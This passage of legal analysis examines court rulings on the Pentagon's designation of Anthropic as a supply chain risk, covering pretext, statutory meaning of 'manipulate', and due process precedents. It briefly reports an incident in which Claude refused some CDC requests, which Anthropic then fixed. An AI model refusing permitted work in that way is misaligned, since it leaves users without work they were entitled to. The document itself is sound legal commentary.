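One of the skipped steps was considering less intrusive measures. Hegseth sent six identical notices to congressional committees, and the government's lawyer conceded in March that none discussed an alternative. Michael later declared that the department had considered less intrusive measures, but he did not name any. The obvious alternative was to use ordinary procurement to stop buying Claude, with the help Amodei had offered. The government argued in its brief that this would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Judge Lin replied that Michael had not raised this concern in his memo, and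 that ordinary procurement rules already appear to limit subcontracts with suppliers the government has barred. The subcontractor argument may be a good one, but the government's lawyers supplied it after the decision.

The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote this one while he was still negotiating the contract. He explained that reorganizations in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers, but the department had not changed the regulation, and he did not claim that the intelligence official was unavailable. Michael may well have understood the technology better, but he was judging the trustworthiness of a company that had just refused his terms. An assessment from another office would have given Hegseth a view from someone outside the dispute. Lin rejected the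 government's argument that these mistakes were harmless.

Lin based her finding of pretext mainly on the dates. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael finished his memo the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday. The vendor's report was the only supporting document from before the announcement. Before then, agencies had worked with Anthropic for more than a year without recording any supply chain concerns. Lin inferred that officials had assembled the file to justify a "foreordained conclusion."

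The government relied on *Biden v. Texas* (2022) to argue that an official may prefer an outcome in advance. The Biden administration had tried to end a policy that made some asylum seekers wait in Mexico. After a court set aside the first attempt, the Department of Homeland Security reconsidered and reached the same result with a fuller explanation. Texas and Missouri objected that the department had made up its mind beforehand, but the Supreme Court did not fault the department for this.

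Lin distinguished the case by how long the officials had taken. Homeland Security had spent six weeks on a question it had already considered once, which the Supreme Court regarded as long enough for a genuine reconsideration, while the Pentagon had spent two business days on a question it had apparently never considered. She also pointed to the accumulation of other oddities, including the missing steps and the abandoned reason. Speed alone would be weak evidence, because a real threat may require a decision within hours, but Hegseth had allowed up to six months to remove Claude, which suggests he did not think the danger was immediate.

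Judge Lin found more evidence of pretext in what officials did around the time of the designation. For example, she could not reconcile Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act with a genuine fear of sabotage.

*Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported that defense leaders had been alarmed to realize how indispensable Anthropic was and that they might lose access to it. That worry appears sincere, and it fits the threat to compel supply. A defender of the Pentagon might reply that the military can depend on a product and still distrust its maker. But the threat does not fit a fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software, since nobody would force a suspected saboteur to keep delivering new versions.

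The "very close" email is harder to explain. On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he had reviewed the latest draft with the department's lawyers and thought the two sides were nearly in agreement. Two days earlier, he had called the company hostile and the threat unacceptable. By March 9, after Anthropic had sued, he saw little chance of reviving the talks, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026).

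### Evidence from outside the record

The government had not included the March 4 email in the administrative record, so Judge Lin needed a reason to consider it under the APA. Ninth Circuit precedent lets a judge look beyond the record when a challenger shows that the agency acted in bad faith, and she regarded pretext as the clearest example of bad faith. She first found significant evidence of pretext in the record itself, and only then admitted the email as further support. This order prevents a challenger from using outside documents to prove the bad faith that is supposed to justify admitting them.

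The email also postdates the decision, but Lin used it as evidence of what Michael seems to have believed about Anthropic the week he wrote the memo, not to judge whether the decision was right. She also admitted Ramasamy's declaration as evidence of pretext, and her conclusion did not depend on the email.

The government objected that Anthropic should have sent Ramasamy's technical explanation to the Pentagon instead of filing it in court. Lin answered that the company could not have done so because it did not learn the basis for the designation until after it sued. The government had meanwhile added Michael's two declarations to its own record, arguing that they explained the department's reasoning more fully. A judge may accept them for that purpose under the rules described earlier. The declarations clarified what Michael had meant by the "approval role" and the questioned operation,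 but they made both accusations look less serious.

### The government's answers

The government denied that it had punished speech. It argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without commenting publicly, and that officials who wanted to punish criticism would not have kept negotiating afterward. Judge Lin thought Michael was trying to make a deal by email while Hegseth and the president were making a public example of the company.

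The government's filings also conflict on whether a contract would have resolved the Pentagon's concerns. In March its lawyers wrote that if Anthropic had agreed to the government's term, "the challenged actions would not have occurred." In the summer they wrote that the Pentagon feared hidden changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights." If the first statement is true, the Pentagon would have trusted Anthropic once it signed, but a signature offers little protection against a company that might secretly sabotage its product.

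At the July hearing, Harlow mainly argued that the government may properly consider trust when it buys AI. He said the army can take a rifle apart to check that the manufacturer followed the specifications, but it cannot inspect a frontier model this way, and each new version gives the developer another chance to add a restriction without disclosing it. He accepted that officials need specific facts to justify a loss of trust. He cited the refusal of the contract term, the question about the operation, concerns about classified details, Anthropic's disclosure of the negotiations and Amodei's hostile message to his staff. He also cited an incident in 2025 in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin pointed out that the agency had been using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and the record showed that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix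 the problem.

She also asked whether a drone maker could just as easily slip new software into each shipment. She was concerned that officials could claim to distrust any contractor that criticized them. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, argued that a real saboteur would promise whatever the Pentagon wanted and then do damage in secret.

Mongan's point is persuasive about a deceitful supplier but less so about a principled one that builds its principles into its products. Emil Michael described the worry about the second kind of supplier on a podcast in the week of the designation. He said that Anthropic's model might have a "policy bias" derived from the company's culture and its constitution (the written principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow), and that he did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with it. This argument was clearer than most of his memo, which mentioned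 only "hidden biases." Officials could have explained it before the decision, with examples, and asked Anthropic to respond.

Finally, the government argued that predicting supply chain risk is within the Pentagon's special expertise, so the court's review "must be most deferential." Lin answered that even with maximum deference, the Pentagon had given no articulable basis for suspecting Anthropic of a future covert act. Her answer is strongest against the claim about shutting off the model, which the government no longer defended, and weaker against the claim about future versions, which is the kind of prediction judges usually leave to officials. But the Pentagon did not explain in the record why its testing would fail to catch an altered model.

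The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, criticized the ruling the next day. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. But he argued that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses." He wrote that a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over operations. In his view, a vendor's power to withhold or alter its technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

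This is a sensible argument for replacing Claude, which Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to do. It is harder to reconcile with Section 3252, which requires an adversary, than with Section 4713, which covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use.

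## Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

Much of Anthropic's other case, over its exclusion under Section 4713, depended on the phrase "otherwise manipulate." Three D.C. Circuit judges handled the case from April on: Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, appointed by President Trump, and Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush. In April they refused, with no recorded dissent, to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. In September Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion, and Henderson dissented.

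### The April order

Anthropic asked for an emergency stay on March 11, two days after it sued. To decide on a stay, a court considers how likely the challenger is to win, whether the challenger will suffer harm that a later victory cannot repair, and how a stay would affect the other side and the public. In its April 8 order, the D.C. Circuit did not decide how likely Anthropic was to win. The judges called the legal issues "novel and difficult" and had found little precedent on them, so they decided the motion by comparing the harms.

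Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The judges accepted that some of this harm was irreparable because the company could not recover the money if it won. But they treated its constitutional injuries as financial too. In their view, a hearing before the exclusion would have been valuable only as a way to keep its contracts, and Anthropic had not shown that the government's actions had discouraged it from speaking during the lawsuit. Other courts have been more willing to treat constitutional injuries as irreparable. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a plurality of the Supreme Court wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury.

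The judges also cited Amodei's statements against the company. He had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and had told his staff in the leaked message that people saw them as "heroes" and that their app had risen to second in the app store.

In the government's favor, the judges cited Hegseth's January order that the military use models without limits on lawful uses, and the safeguards that Anthropic builds into Claude and its updates. They also mentioned a recent disagreement over military operations and Amodei's accusation that the department had told "just straight up lies." They wrote that making the military keep using Claude during a war would be "a substantial judicial imposition on military operations."

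It is not clear that a stay would have required the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. Judge Lin's March injunction in the other case had restored Anthropic's legal position without requiring the Pentagon to buy anything. The D.C. Circuit judges had some basis for their concern, because the Pentagon had already canceled its contracts with Anthropic and told other contractors to stop using the company on its projects, and a stay might have undone some of that. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon was undermining its own argument by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

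The judges could consider Amodei's leaked message because the record rule does not apply when a court weighs the harms of a stay. The message could not have helped justify the determination itself, which is dated the day before the leak.

The order also required both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Anthropic's evidence about classified networks mostly concerned what happens after delivery, but the majority later based its decision on what the company does before delivery.

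### Between the argument and the ruling

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, and one supported the Pentagon. The judges heard the case on May 19, and the written arguments continued until August.

According to the D.C. Circuit docket, the government wrote to the court a week before the hearing to update statements in its brief and a declaration. Two days after the hearing, the judges asked for more briefs. On June 4, Anthropic told them it had received the department's decision on whether to reconsider the exclusion. By June 18, the company had filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first, and both sides filed another round of briefs. Henderson would have refused those extra briefs. The department therefore had two opportunities to explain itself before the court ruled.

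### What "manipulate" means

The definition in Section 4713 covers the ways "any person" might sabotage a product, "maliciously" add unwanted functions to it, extract data from it, or "otherwise manipulate" it at any stage from design to retirement. The person must act so as to spy on, block, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product's use. Anthropic argued that the government had no evidence that the company meant any harm, but Katsas, writing for the majority, held that motive does not matter.

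The wording gives this reading some support. "Maliciously" describes only the introduction of unwanted functions, though Congress could have put it at the start of the list to cover every item. "Any person" includes a friendly American supplier as well as a foreign enemy. When Congress wrote Section 4713, eight years after Section 3252, it used "otherwise manipulate" where the older law had "otherwise subvert."

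Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, points out that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. A dictionary does not settle the matter, because "manipulate" can mean to control something skillfully or to control it by unfair means. The majority's ruling depended on the first, neutral meaning, under which a supplier that openly limits its product out of principle can still be a supply chain risk.

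### Restrictions trained into the model

In its September opinion, the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that Anthropic's ordinary training of Claude counted as manipulation. It quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who described training Claude on a constitution so that it follows "a set of normative principles." Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. Judge Katsas wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked.

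He gave the same answer to Anthropic's argument that it has no kill switch. Anthropic cannot reach a copy of Claude on a classified network, but it retrains the model for each new version, so it can add a restriction before the military receives that version. Anthropic's evidence that it cannot patch a delivered copy supported the majority's reasoning, because any improvement the military wants has to come as a new model.

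Judge Lin had found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Katsas's argument therefore depends on officials' prediction that Anthropic would train those limits, or something like them, into a later version and that the Pentagon would install it. The Pentagon could keep the old version instead, but it would then fall behind other militaries. The majority left that prediction to the officials.

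Katsas also relied on the recent dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. He wrote that the dispute left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended." Judge Lin had seen only an ambiguous remark in the same incident, and the public evidence does not show that Anthropic objected to the operation. A contract dispute also does not change the behavior of a model the military already has.

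The evidence of refusals has a similar weakness, because the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the commercial version of Claude.

### Reasons that changed after March 3

Judge Lin had treated the government's abandoned claim, that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, as a sign of pretext. The majority did not fault the department for dropping the claim and upheld the exclusion because of the risk in training and updates.

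That was consistent with the Chenery rule, since the March 3 papers had already mentioned the updates. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court took the department's stated reasons largely from Michael's memo. The D.C. Circuit had also said in *BDPCS v. FCC* (2003) that when an agency gives several grounds for a decision, it would uphold the decision if any one of them was valid, unless the challenger showed that the agency would not have acted on that ground alone. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to show that Hegseth would not have excluded it if he had known that it could not shut Claude off.

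The majority's use of Claude's constitution is harder to defend. Michael's memo mentioned "hidden biases," but he made the clearer argument on a podcast, where he said that Anthropic trains its principles into Claude. Katsas supported that argument with Anthropic's descriptions of its training and wrote that the company "admits" it encodes restrictions. Judge Friedman had refused to let the Pentagon use DJI's admission in that way.

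A defender of the majority could answer that the memo had already raised the concern that Anthropic might alter its model, and that the company's statements only explained that concern. The June decision also helps the government, because an agency may give new reasons when it makes a new decision. If the department adopted the training argument in June, a court reviewing that decision could consider it, even if Michael had not developed it in March.

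### The clean break

Sections 4713 and 3252 have the same condition about less intrusive measures. Judge Lin had faulted Hegseth under Section 3252 for not discussing any alternative. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the department wanted a clean break with Anthropic, and held that this satisfied the duty to consider lesser measures.

That conclusion follows fairly naturally from how the majority defined the risk. If the danger is that Anthropic controls how each version is trained, a contractual promise would not remove it. Ending direct purchases would only partly solve the problem, because the military could still receive Claude in another contractor's product. The majority mentioned this possibility when it described the risk as one of integration "by the Department or its contractors."

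But the department's preference for a clean break does not explain why a milder measure would have failed, and almost any agency that excludes a supplier could say it wanted a clean break. The Pentagon could have refused updates until it had tested them or, without making a formal finding of risk, told its main contractors to use another model. Either measure might have been inadequate, but the statute requires the Secretary to decide that.

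### Why the majority rejected the speech claim

A company claiming First Amendment retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's discussion. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected and that the exclusion was serious enough, but wrote that "we can discern no causal connection between the two."

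Katsas concluded from the order of events that Anthropic was excluded for refusing the "all lawful uses" term, not for its opinions. The company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published his January essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons in democracies. They acted only when he refused the term.

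Anthropic pointed to Hegseth's post, which attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology." Katsas replied that such language "seldom provides a sound basis for judging the lawfulness of federal executive action." He added that, insults aside, the post was about the company's refusal to give the military unrestricted access, and that the "nub of this dispute was contractual."

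The sequence is good evidence that advocacy alone did not lead to the exclusion. It is weaker evidence about the last few weeks, when Anthropic was refusing a contract term and publicly criticizing the Pentagon's position. Michael's memo listed the company's use of the press among the reasons its risk level had risen, and Judge Lin had treated that as direct evidence of retaliation. The government could still have won by showing that it would have excluded Anthropic for the refusal alone. But under that argument speech could have played some part, while Katsas found no connection at all.

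He also wrote that the First Amendment did not require the department to continue a contract it considered dangerous. That reasoning applies to a lost contract, but Anthropic was mainly challenging a formal finding that also kept it out of other companies' work for the Pentagon.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's due process claim, finding that the Pentagon had given the company prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

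### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson concluded that Section 4713 did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not reach the speech claim. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the other verbs in the definition. Sabotaging a product, maliciously adding functions to it and extracting data from it all involve subversion or deceit, so in her view the phrase covers only similar conduct. Anthropic had openly insisted on limits in its contract and refused to remove them, which was neither subversion nor deceit.

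She had said much the same at the May hearing, telling the lawyers, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She added that Michael had done his best in the memo to present the company as having a bad motive.

Courts often read the general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a fishing captain accused of having undersized grouper thrown overboard to hide them from investigators. The law made it a crime to destroy "any record, document, or tangible object" for that purpose. Four of the five justices who voted for him reasoned that "tangible object," coming after "record" and "document," covered only things that store information and so did not include fish.

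Henderson's reading also explains why Congress wrote "maliciously." If any deliberate change to a product's function counts as manipulation, then adding an unwanted function without malice is already covered, and the word has no effect. The majority's best reply is that Congress chose a broader verb than "subvert," presumably to cover something more. But "manipulate" is also broader than "subvert" on Henderson's reading, because a person can manipulate a product deceitfully without subverting a whole system.

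Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, each developer therefore poses a risk that the statute covers, and the main protection left is the Secretary's own judgment of whether an exclusion is necessary. Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still stop buying from a supplier whose terms it disliked, but it would have to find another way to keep that supplier's product out of its contractors' work.

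### Two courts and one memo

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, for national security systems | Section 4713, for wider information technology purchases |
| Definition of risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Manipulation by "any person," with or without a bad motive |
| Material considered | The Pentagon's record, with limited outside evidence on technical background and bad faith | A joint appendix that included Anthropic's own accounts of how it trains Claude |
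| Deference | Even with maximum deference, she found no articulable basis for suspecting Anthropic | Left the weighing of a new technology's risks to the Secretary |
| Evidence of motive | Officials' posts, the memo's complaint about the press, the threat to compel supply and the "very close" email | The course of the negotiations; gave the language of Hegseth's post little weight |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Denied both petitions, 2–1 |

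Differences between the statutes explain some of the disagreement. Katsas never had to decide whether an American company in a contract dispute is "an adversary," which was one of the government's main difficulties in California. "Manipulate" in Section 4713 also covers more conduct than "subvert" in Section 3252. A judge could reasonably agree with Lin about Section 3252 and with Katsas about Section 4713. But Henderson's dissent suggests that the wording was not decisive, because she read the broader statute much as Lin had read the narrower one.

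The two courts also reviewed somewhat different actions. Lin reviewed the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, along with the designation. Those actions went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems, which made punishment a more plausible explanation for all of them. The D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion that, as its judges noted in April, left contractors free to use Claude in work for other customers.

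The rest of the disagreement comes from how the judges treated the government's reasons. Whether officials retaliated against Anthropic for its speech does not depend on the wording of the supply chain laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions on that question despite considering the same officials and much the same events. Lin gave weight to what officials wrote and did in the week of the designation, while Katsas started from the preceding two years, when officials had tolerated the company's views.

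Lin and the majority also differed over gaps in the Pentagon's explanation. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Lin called the record "slim" and asked why the department's testing would fail to catch an altered model. The majority found ample support for the risk because training the model gave Anthropic the ability to cause the harm. Lin's question seems the better one under ordinary review of an agency's reasoning, since every developer can alter a new model. The majority's approach is easier to defend if a supplier's ability and a recent quarrel are all that officials can know before something goes wrong.

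### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. Losing parties often request rehearing but seldom get it. A majority of the court's active judges must vote for rehearing by the full court, and the federal rules reserve it for decisions that conflict with precedent or raise a question of exceptional importance.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the petition. Anthropic argues that the case meets both tests, that the majority's reading of Section 4713 "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors," and that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. Anthropic also cites the conflict with Lin's ruling, but that carries less formal weight because the rules concern conflicts with the Supreme Court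 and other appeals courts, not with trial judges. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the petition's practical warning that companies now risk punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands.

A week later, former CIA Director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had also supported Anthropic before the ruling, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain about where they stand. That concern is reasonable, because a contractor can avoid sabotage but cannot easily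 know which of its contract terms an official will later call a threat.

Frazier argues that what Congress said when it considered the law points to different threats from the one the majority found. Congress passed the law in December 2018, after the government had ordered agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. That situation differs greatly from a contract dispute with an American supplier. But many judges will not use legislative history to narrow words they consider clear, so the argument will persuade them only if they find "manipulate" ambiguous.

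Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, approved of the decision on the grounds that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. In August, Thayer had made a similar argument against Lin's ruling, and the majority's focus on uncertainty about how Claude would perform resembles his reasoning. Eastman and Thayer's argument about reliance does not settle whether the Pentagon may also declare a supplier a security risk.

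The full court had not ruled on the rehearing petition by late November, when Morse predicted that the judges would grant it. Judge Bradley Garcia, who wrote the August opinion holding the Pentagon to the Chenery rule in DJI's case, could vote on the petition. If the court grants it, the court's rules ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it. If the court refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

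## What the affected company must be told

Anthropic also complains in its rehearing petition that Hegseth excluded it before hearing from it. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond first. Section 3252 and Section 1260H, the law behind the list of Chinese military companies, do not. Under those two laws, a company that wants to hear the case against it in advance has to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take the liberty or property of a person, including a corporation, "without due process of law."

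### When the government owes a company notice

The company must first show that it is losing something the Constitution protects. Land and completed purchases count as property, but the hope of future government contracts usually does not, because nobody has a right to sell to the government. A company that loses only possible future contracts can instead claim a loss of liberty under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, which requires damage to its reputation plus the loss of a legal right.

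In the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia traced this doctrine to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971). In that case, a police chief posted notices in every liquor store in town forbidding sales to a woman he considered an excessive drinker. The Supreme Court held that she should have had notice and a hearing, because the posting disgraced her and also took away a right that other citizens had. Disgrace alone is not enough to trigger that protection. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police sent shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man no court had convicted, and the Court found no violation of due process.

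The right a supplier loses is the chance to compete for government work on the same terms as everyone else. The supplier does not have to prove that it would have won a contract. But the government probably owes no notice to a company whose contract it simply lets lapse.

Once a company shows a protected interest, the judge decides how much process it should get, using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The judge weighs the company's interest, the risk that the agency's procedures will produce a mistake and how far better procedures would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra steps. Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed medical reports and a questionnaire. The Supreme Court held that a chance to respond in writing beforehand and a hearing afterward were enough. Companies in security cases likewise rarely get more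 than a written exchange, and the parties mostly argue about when it must happen.

### Foreign companies

A foreign company with no connection to the United States may have no such claim. In 1999 the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka challenged their designations as terrorist organizations. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenges, writing that a foreign entity without property or presence in the country has "no constitutional rights, under the due process clause or otherwise." Judge Lin suggested that this is why Section 3252 lacks the advance procedures that normally protect contractors. Congress presumably expected the targets to be mostly hostile foreigners.

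A Chinese AI laboratory that has no American office, staff or assets and only publishes models for anyone to download would probably have no due process claim if US agencies banned its models. A subsidiary in the United States could change that. The Section 1260H list covers only companies operating in the United States, so the Pentagon would have trouble arguing that a listed company has no ties there. A foreign supplier can also rely on any notice that a statute requires, whether or not the Constitution protects the supplier.

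### The minimum courts have set

Two years later the D.C. Circuit heard another challenge from the People's Mojahedin, joined by the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which the State Department had designated as the same organization under another name. The Council had an office in Washington and an interest in a small bank account, and the court found this was enough of a presence in the country to claim due process rights. A designation freezes a group's money in American banks and makes it a crime to support the group. The law let the Secretary of State compile the file supporting a designation without telling the group anything.

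In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (*NCRI*, 2001), the court held that once the Secretary had tentatively decided to designate the groups, she had to notify them, give them the unclassified material she meant to rely on, and let them reply at least in writing. She could postpone these steps only by showing a particular need. The court left the designations in place while she complied. The department kept the People's Mojahedin on the list after hearing from it, and the court upheld that decision in 2003.

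In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), a charity had to guess at the accusations against it. The Treasury froze the assets of the Oregon charity, which was connected to a larger Saudi organization, in February 2004 and designated it as a supporter of terrorism seven months later. The charity sent in documents to defend itself, but it could work out only one of the Treasury's three reasons. The Ninth Circuit accepted that officials could freeze the money without warning, since the charity might otherwise have moved it, but held that they should then have explained their reasons promptly. The charity still lost on that point because the judges concluded that a better-informed reply would not have changed the designation.

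*Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) concerned an American company, owned by two Chinese nationals, that had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, in and near airspace that the Navy used for training. A committee of federal agencies reviewed the purchase, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Ralls had met with the committee and answered its questions, but the government had not told it what evidence raised concern. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had a property right in the projects and that the government should have shown it the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond.

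*Ralls* matters for AI companies because it involved a presidential order. The APA does not cover the president, but due process can still entitle a company to the unclassified basis for his decision. That entitlement is the closest thing a company has to a right to reasons for a presidential order.

### The Hesai ruling

Hesai, a Chinese company, makes lidar sensors, which measure distances with light so that a self-driving car can map its surroundings. The Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company on January 31, 2024. Hesai disputed the Pentagon's case in letters in March and April and sued in May. While the suit was pending, the Pentagon told Judge Paul Friedman that it had new information and expected to decide again. On October 15 it took Hesai off the list and immediately put it back, citing additional grounds and evidence. Hesai saw the unclassified file only after that decision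 was final.

Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports that even then the file lacked an article suggesting a link between Hesai and a state company founded to supply electronics to the Chinese military. Hesai objected that the Pentagon had added the article to the record three weeks after Hesai asked for judgment. The Pentagon swore that it had considered the article and left it out through an "administrative error," and Friedman accepted the article as evidence.

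Friedman upheld the listing in July 2025. He did not decide whether the Pentagon owed Hesai advance notice, because he saw no sign that the lack of notice had hurt the company. He cited Hesai's letters of March and April 2024 as evidence that it had a chance to respond, according to MLex's *Hesai Technology denied judgment against US DOD in APA case* (2025).

On August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit reversed. The Pentagon did not dispute that a listing hurts a company's reputation, but argued that Hesai had not named any contract or grant it wanted and could not get. Garcia answered that being disqualified is itself the loss, and that no one in the liquor case had asked whether the woman planned to buy a drink. He did not decide what would happen if a company had no interest in government work.

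It matters which version of the stigma-plus doctrine a company argues. In another version, the label is so damaging that it broadly shuts the company out of its trade. DJI relied only on that version, and the law firm White & Case reported that Friedman had ruled in 2025 that the harm was not serious enough, partly because DJI could still operate. Hesai relied on the contracts and funding that listed companies automatically lose. That loss will grow next year, when contractors will become unable to supply the Pentagon with certain products that include a listed company's goods or services, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

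The Pentagon said it could skip advance notice because the list protects national security. Garcia replied that *NCRI* had already rejected that argument. Security can affect what the government discloses, but it does not by itself justify delaying notice. The Pentagon also warned that companies might use advance notice to spin off assets or hide their ownership. Garcia found this hard to believe of Hesai, a publicly traded company that had been on the list for months and knew of the Pentagon's interest.

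He also refused to treat the error as harmless. Hesai's letters had answered the January listing, and the October listing differed from it in important ways. The judges could not know what Hesai would have said about the new evidence, so they would not assume that its response would have made no difference.

The court sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the 2024 listing in force, as it had done in *NCRI*. By then the Pentagon had listed Hesai again, in June 2026, with published reasons. Garcia noted that this weakened the case for keeping the old listing but also made canceling it less useful. The Pentagon may again have failed to consult the company before issuing the new listing.

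The People's Mojahedin's experience suggests that this remedy can be slow. In 2010 it won a similar ruling because the State Department had not let it answer the unclassified evidence before refusing to remove it from the terrorist list. The department removed the group two years later, and only after the court set a deadline for a decision.

### Two answers on urgency

Nine days after *Hesai*, Judge Lin applied it to Anthropic. She saw no principled difference between a supply chain risk designation and a listing as a Chinese military company. The government argued that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, since its revenue had grown in the spring. She gave this argument little weight because her injunction was already blocking the government's actions at that point.

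The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no urgency. The Pentagon tested each version of Claude before using it, and its audit for malicious changes had reported none. Concerns about future versions could wait because the Pentagon decided when to install them. The government pointed out that the designation letter gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal and that the company could sue. Judge Lin held that a remedy after a decision does not excuse skipping the one before it without a strong reason, and the two social media posts had not offered even an appeal. She also rejected the argument that the Pentagon satisfied the Constitution by complying with Section 3252.

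The D.C. Circuit started from Section 4713, which expressly allows for urgency. An agency head who delays notice must give it, along with a chance to respond, as soon as practicable. In April the court listed the meaning of urgency among the novel and difficult questions in the case. In September, according to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the need to move quickly justified giving Anthropic its chance to respond after the exclusion.

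Anthropic got more process under this statute than under the other one. The Pentagon sent it a supplemental notice with supporting materials on March 19. Anthropic replied, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider. The majority treated any violation of the statute's notice rule as harmless because Anthropic had by then made its case and lost. The government had stressed the same difference in a September 3 letter to the court, quoted in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

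That explains why a court might accept the later process, but it does not show that the Pentagon was in a hurry. Both courts had the same facts about urgency, including the six months the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. Judge Lin's view of the urgency seems better. A defender of the majority could answer that the long phase-out shows how hard Claude was to replace, and that the urgent task was to stop contractors from building it into more systems, but the Pentagon could have paused new work with Claude for two weeks while it heard from Anthropic.

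The September ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which the same court issued five weeks earlier. In that case, Garcia demanded a "particularized" explanation of why advance notice would cause harm. The majority can distinguish the cases, because Section 1260H has no emergency provision and the Pentagon had not claimed it needed to list Hesai within days. Still, a statute cannot lower the constitutional minimum, and a conflict between two D.C. Circuit rulings gives Anthropic a stronger argument for rehearing than the conflict with Lin's ruling does.

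### How an early reply can change the reasons

In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a school board had fired a security guard for failing to disclose a felony conviction on his job application, which he said he had believed was a misdemeanor. The Supreme Court held that the board should have let him respond before firing him, partly because an official with discretion is most open to persuasion before acting. An official is likely to be even harder to persuade after announcing a decision publicly. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, and he was also the person who later considered Anthropic's request to reconsider it.

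The main fear in Emil Michael's memo, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, rested on a technical mistake. Lin thought Anthropic could "readily" have corrected it beforehand.

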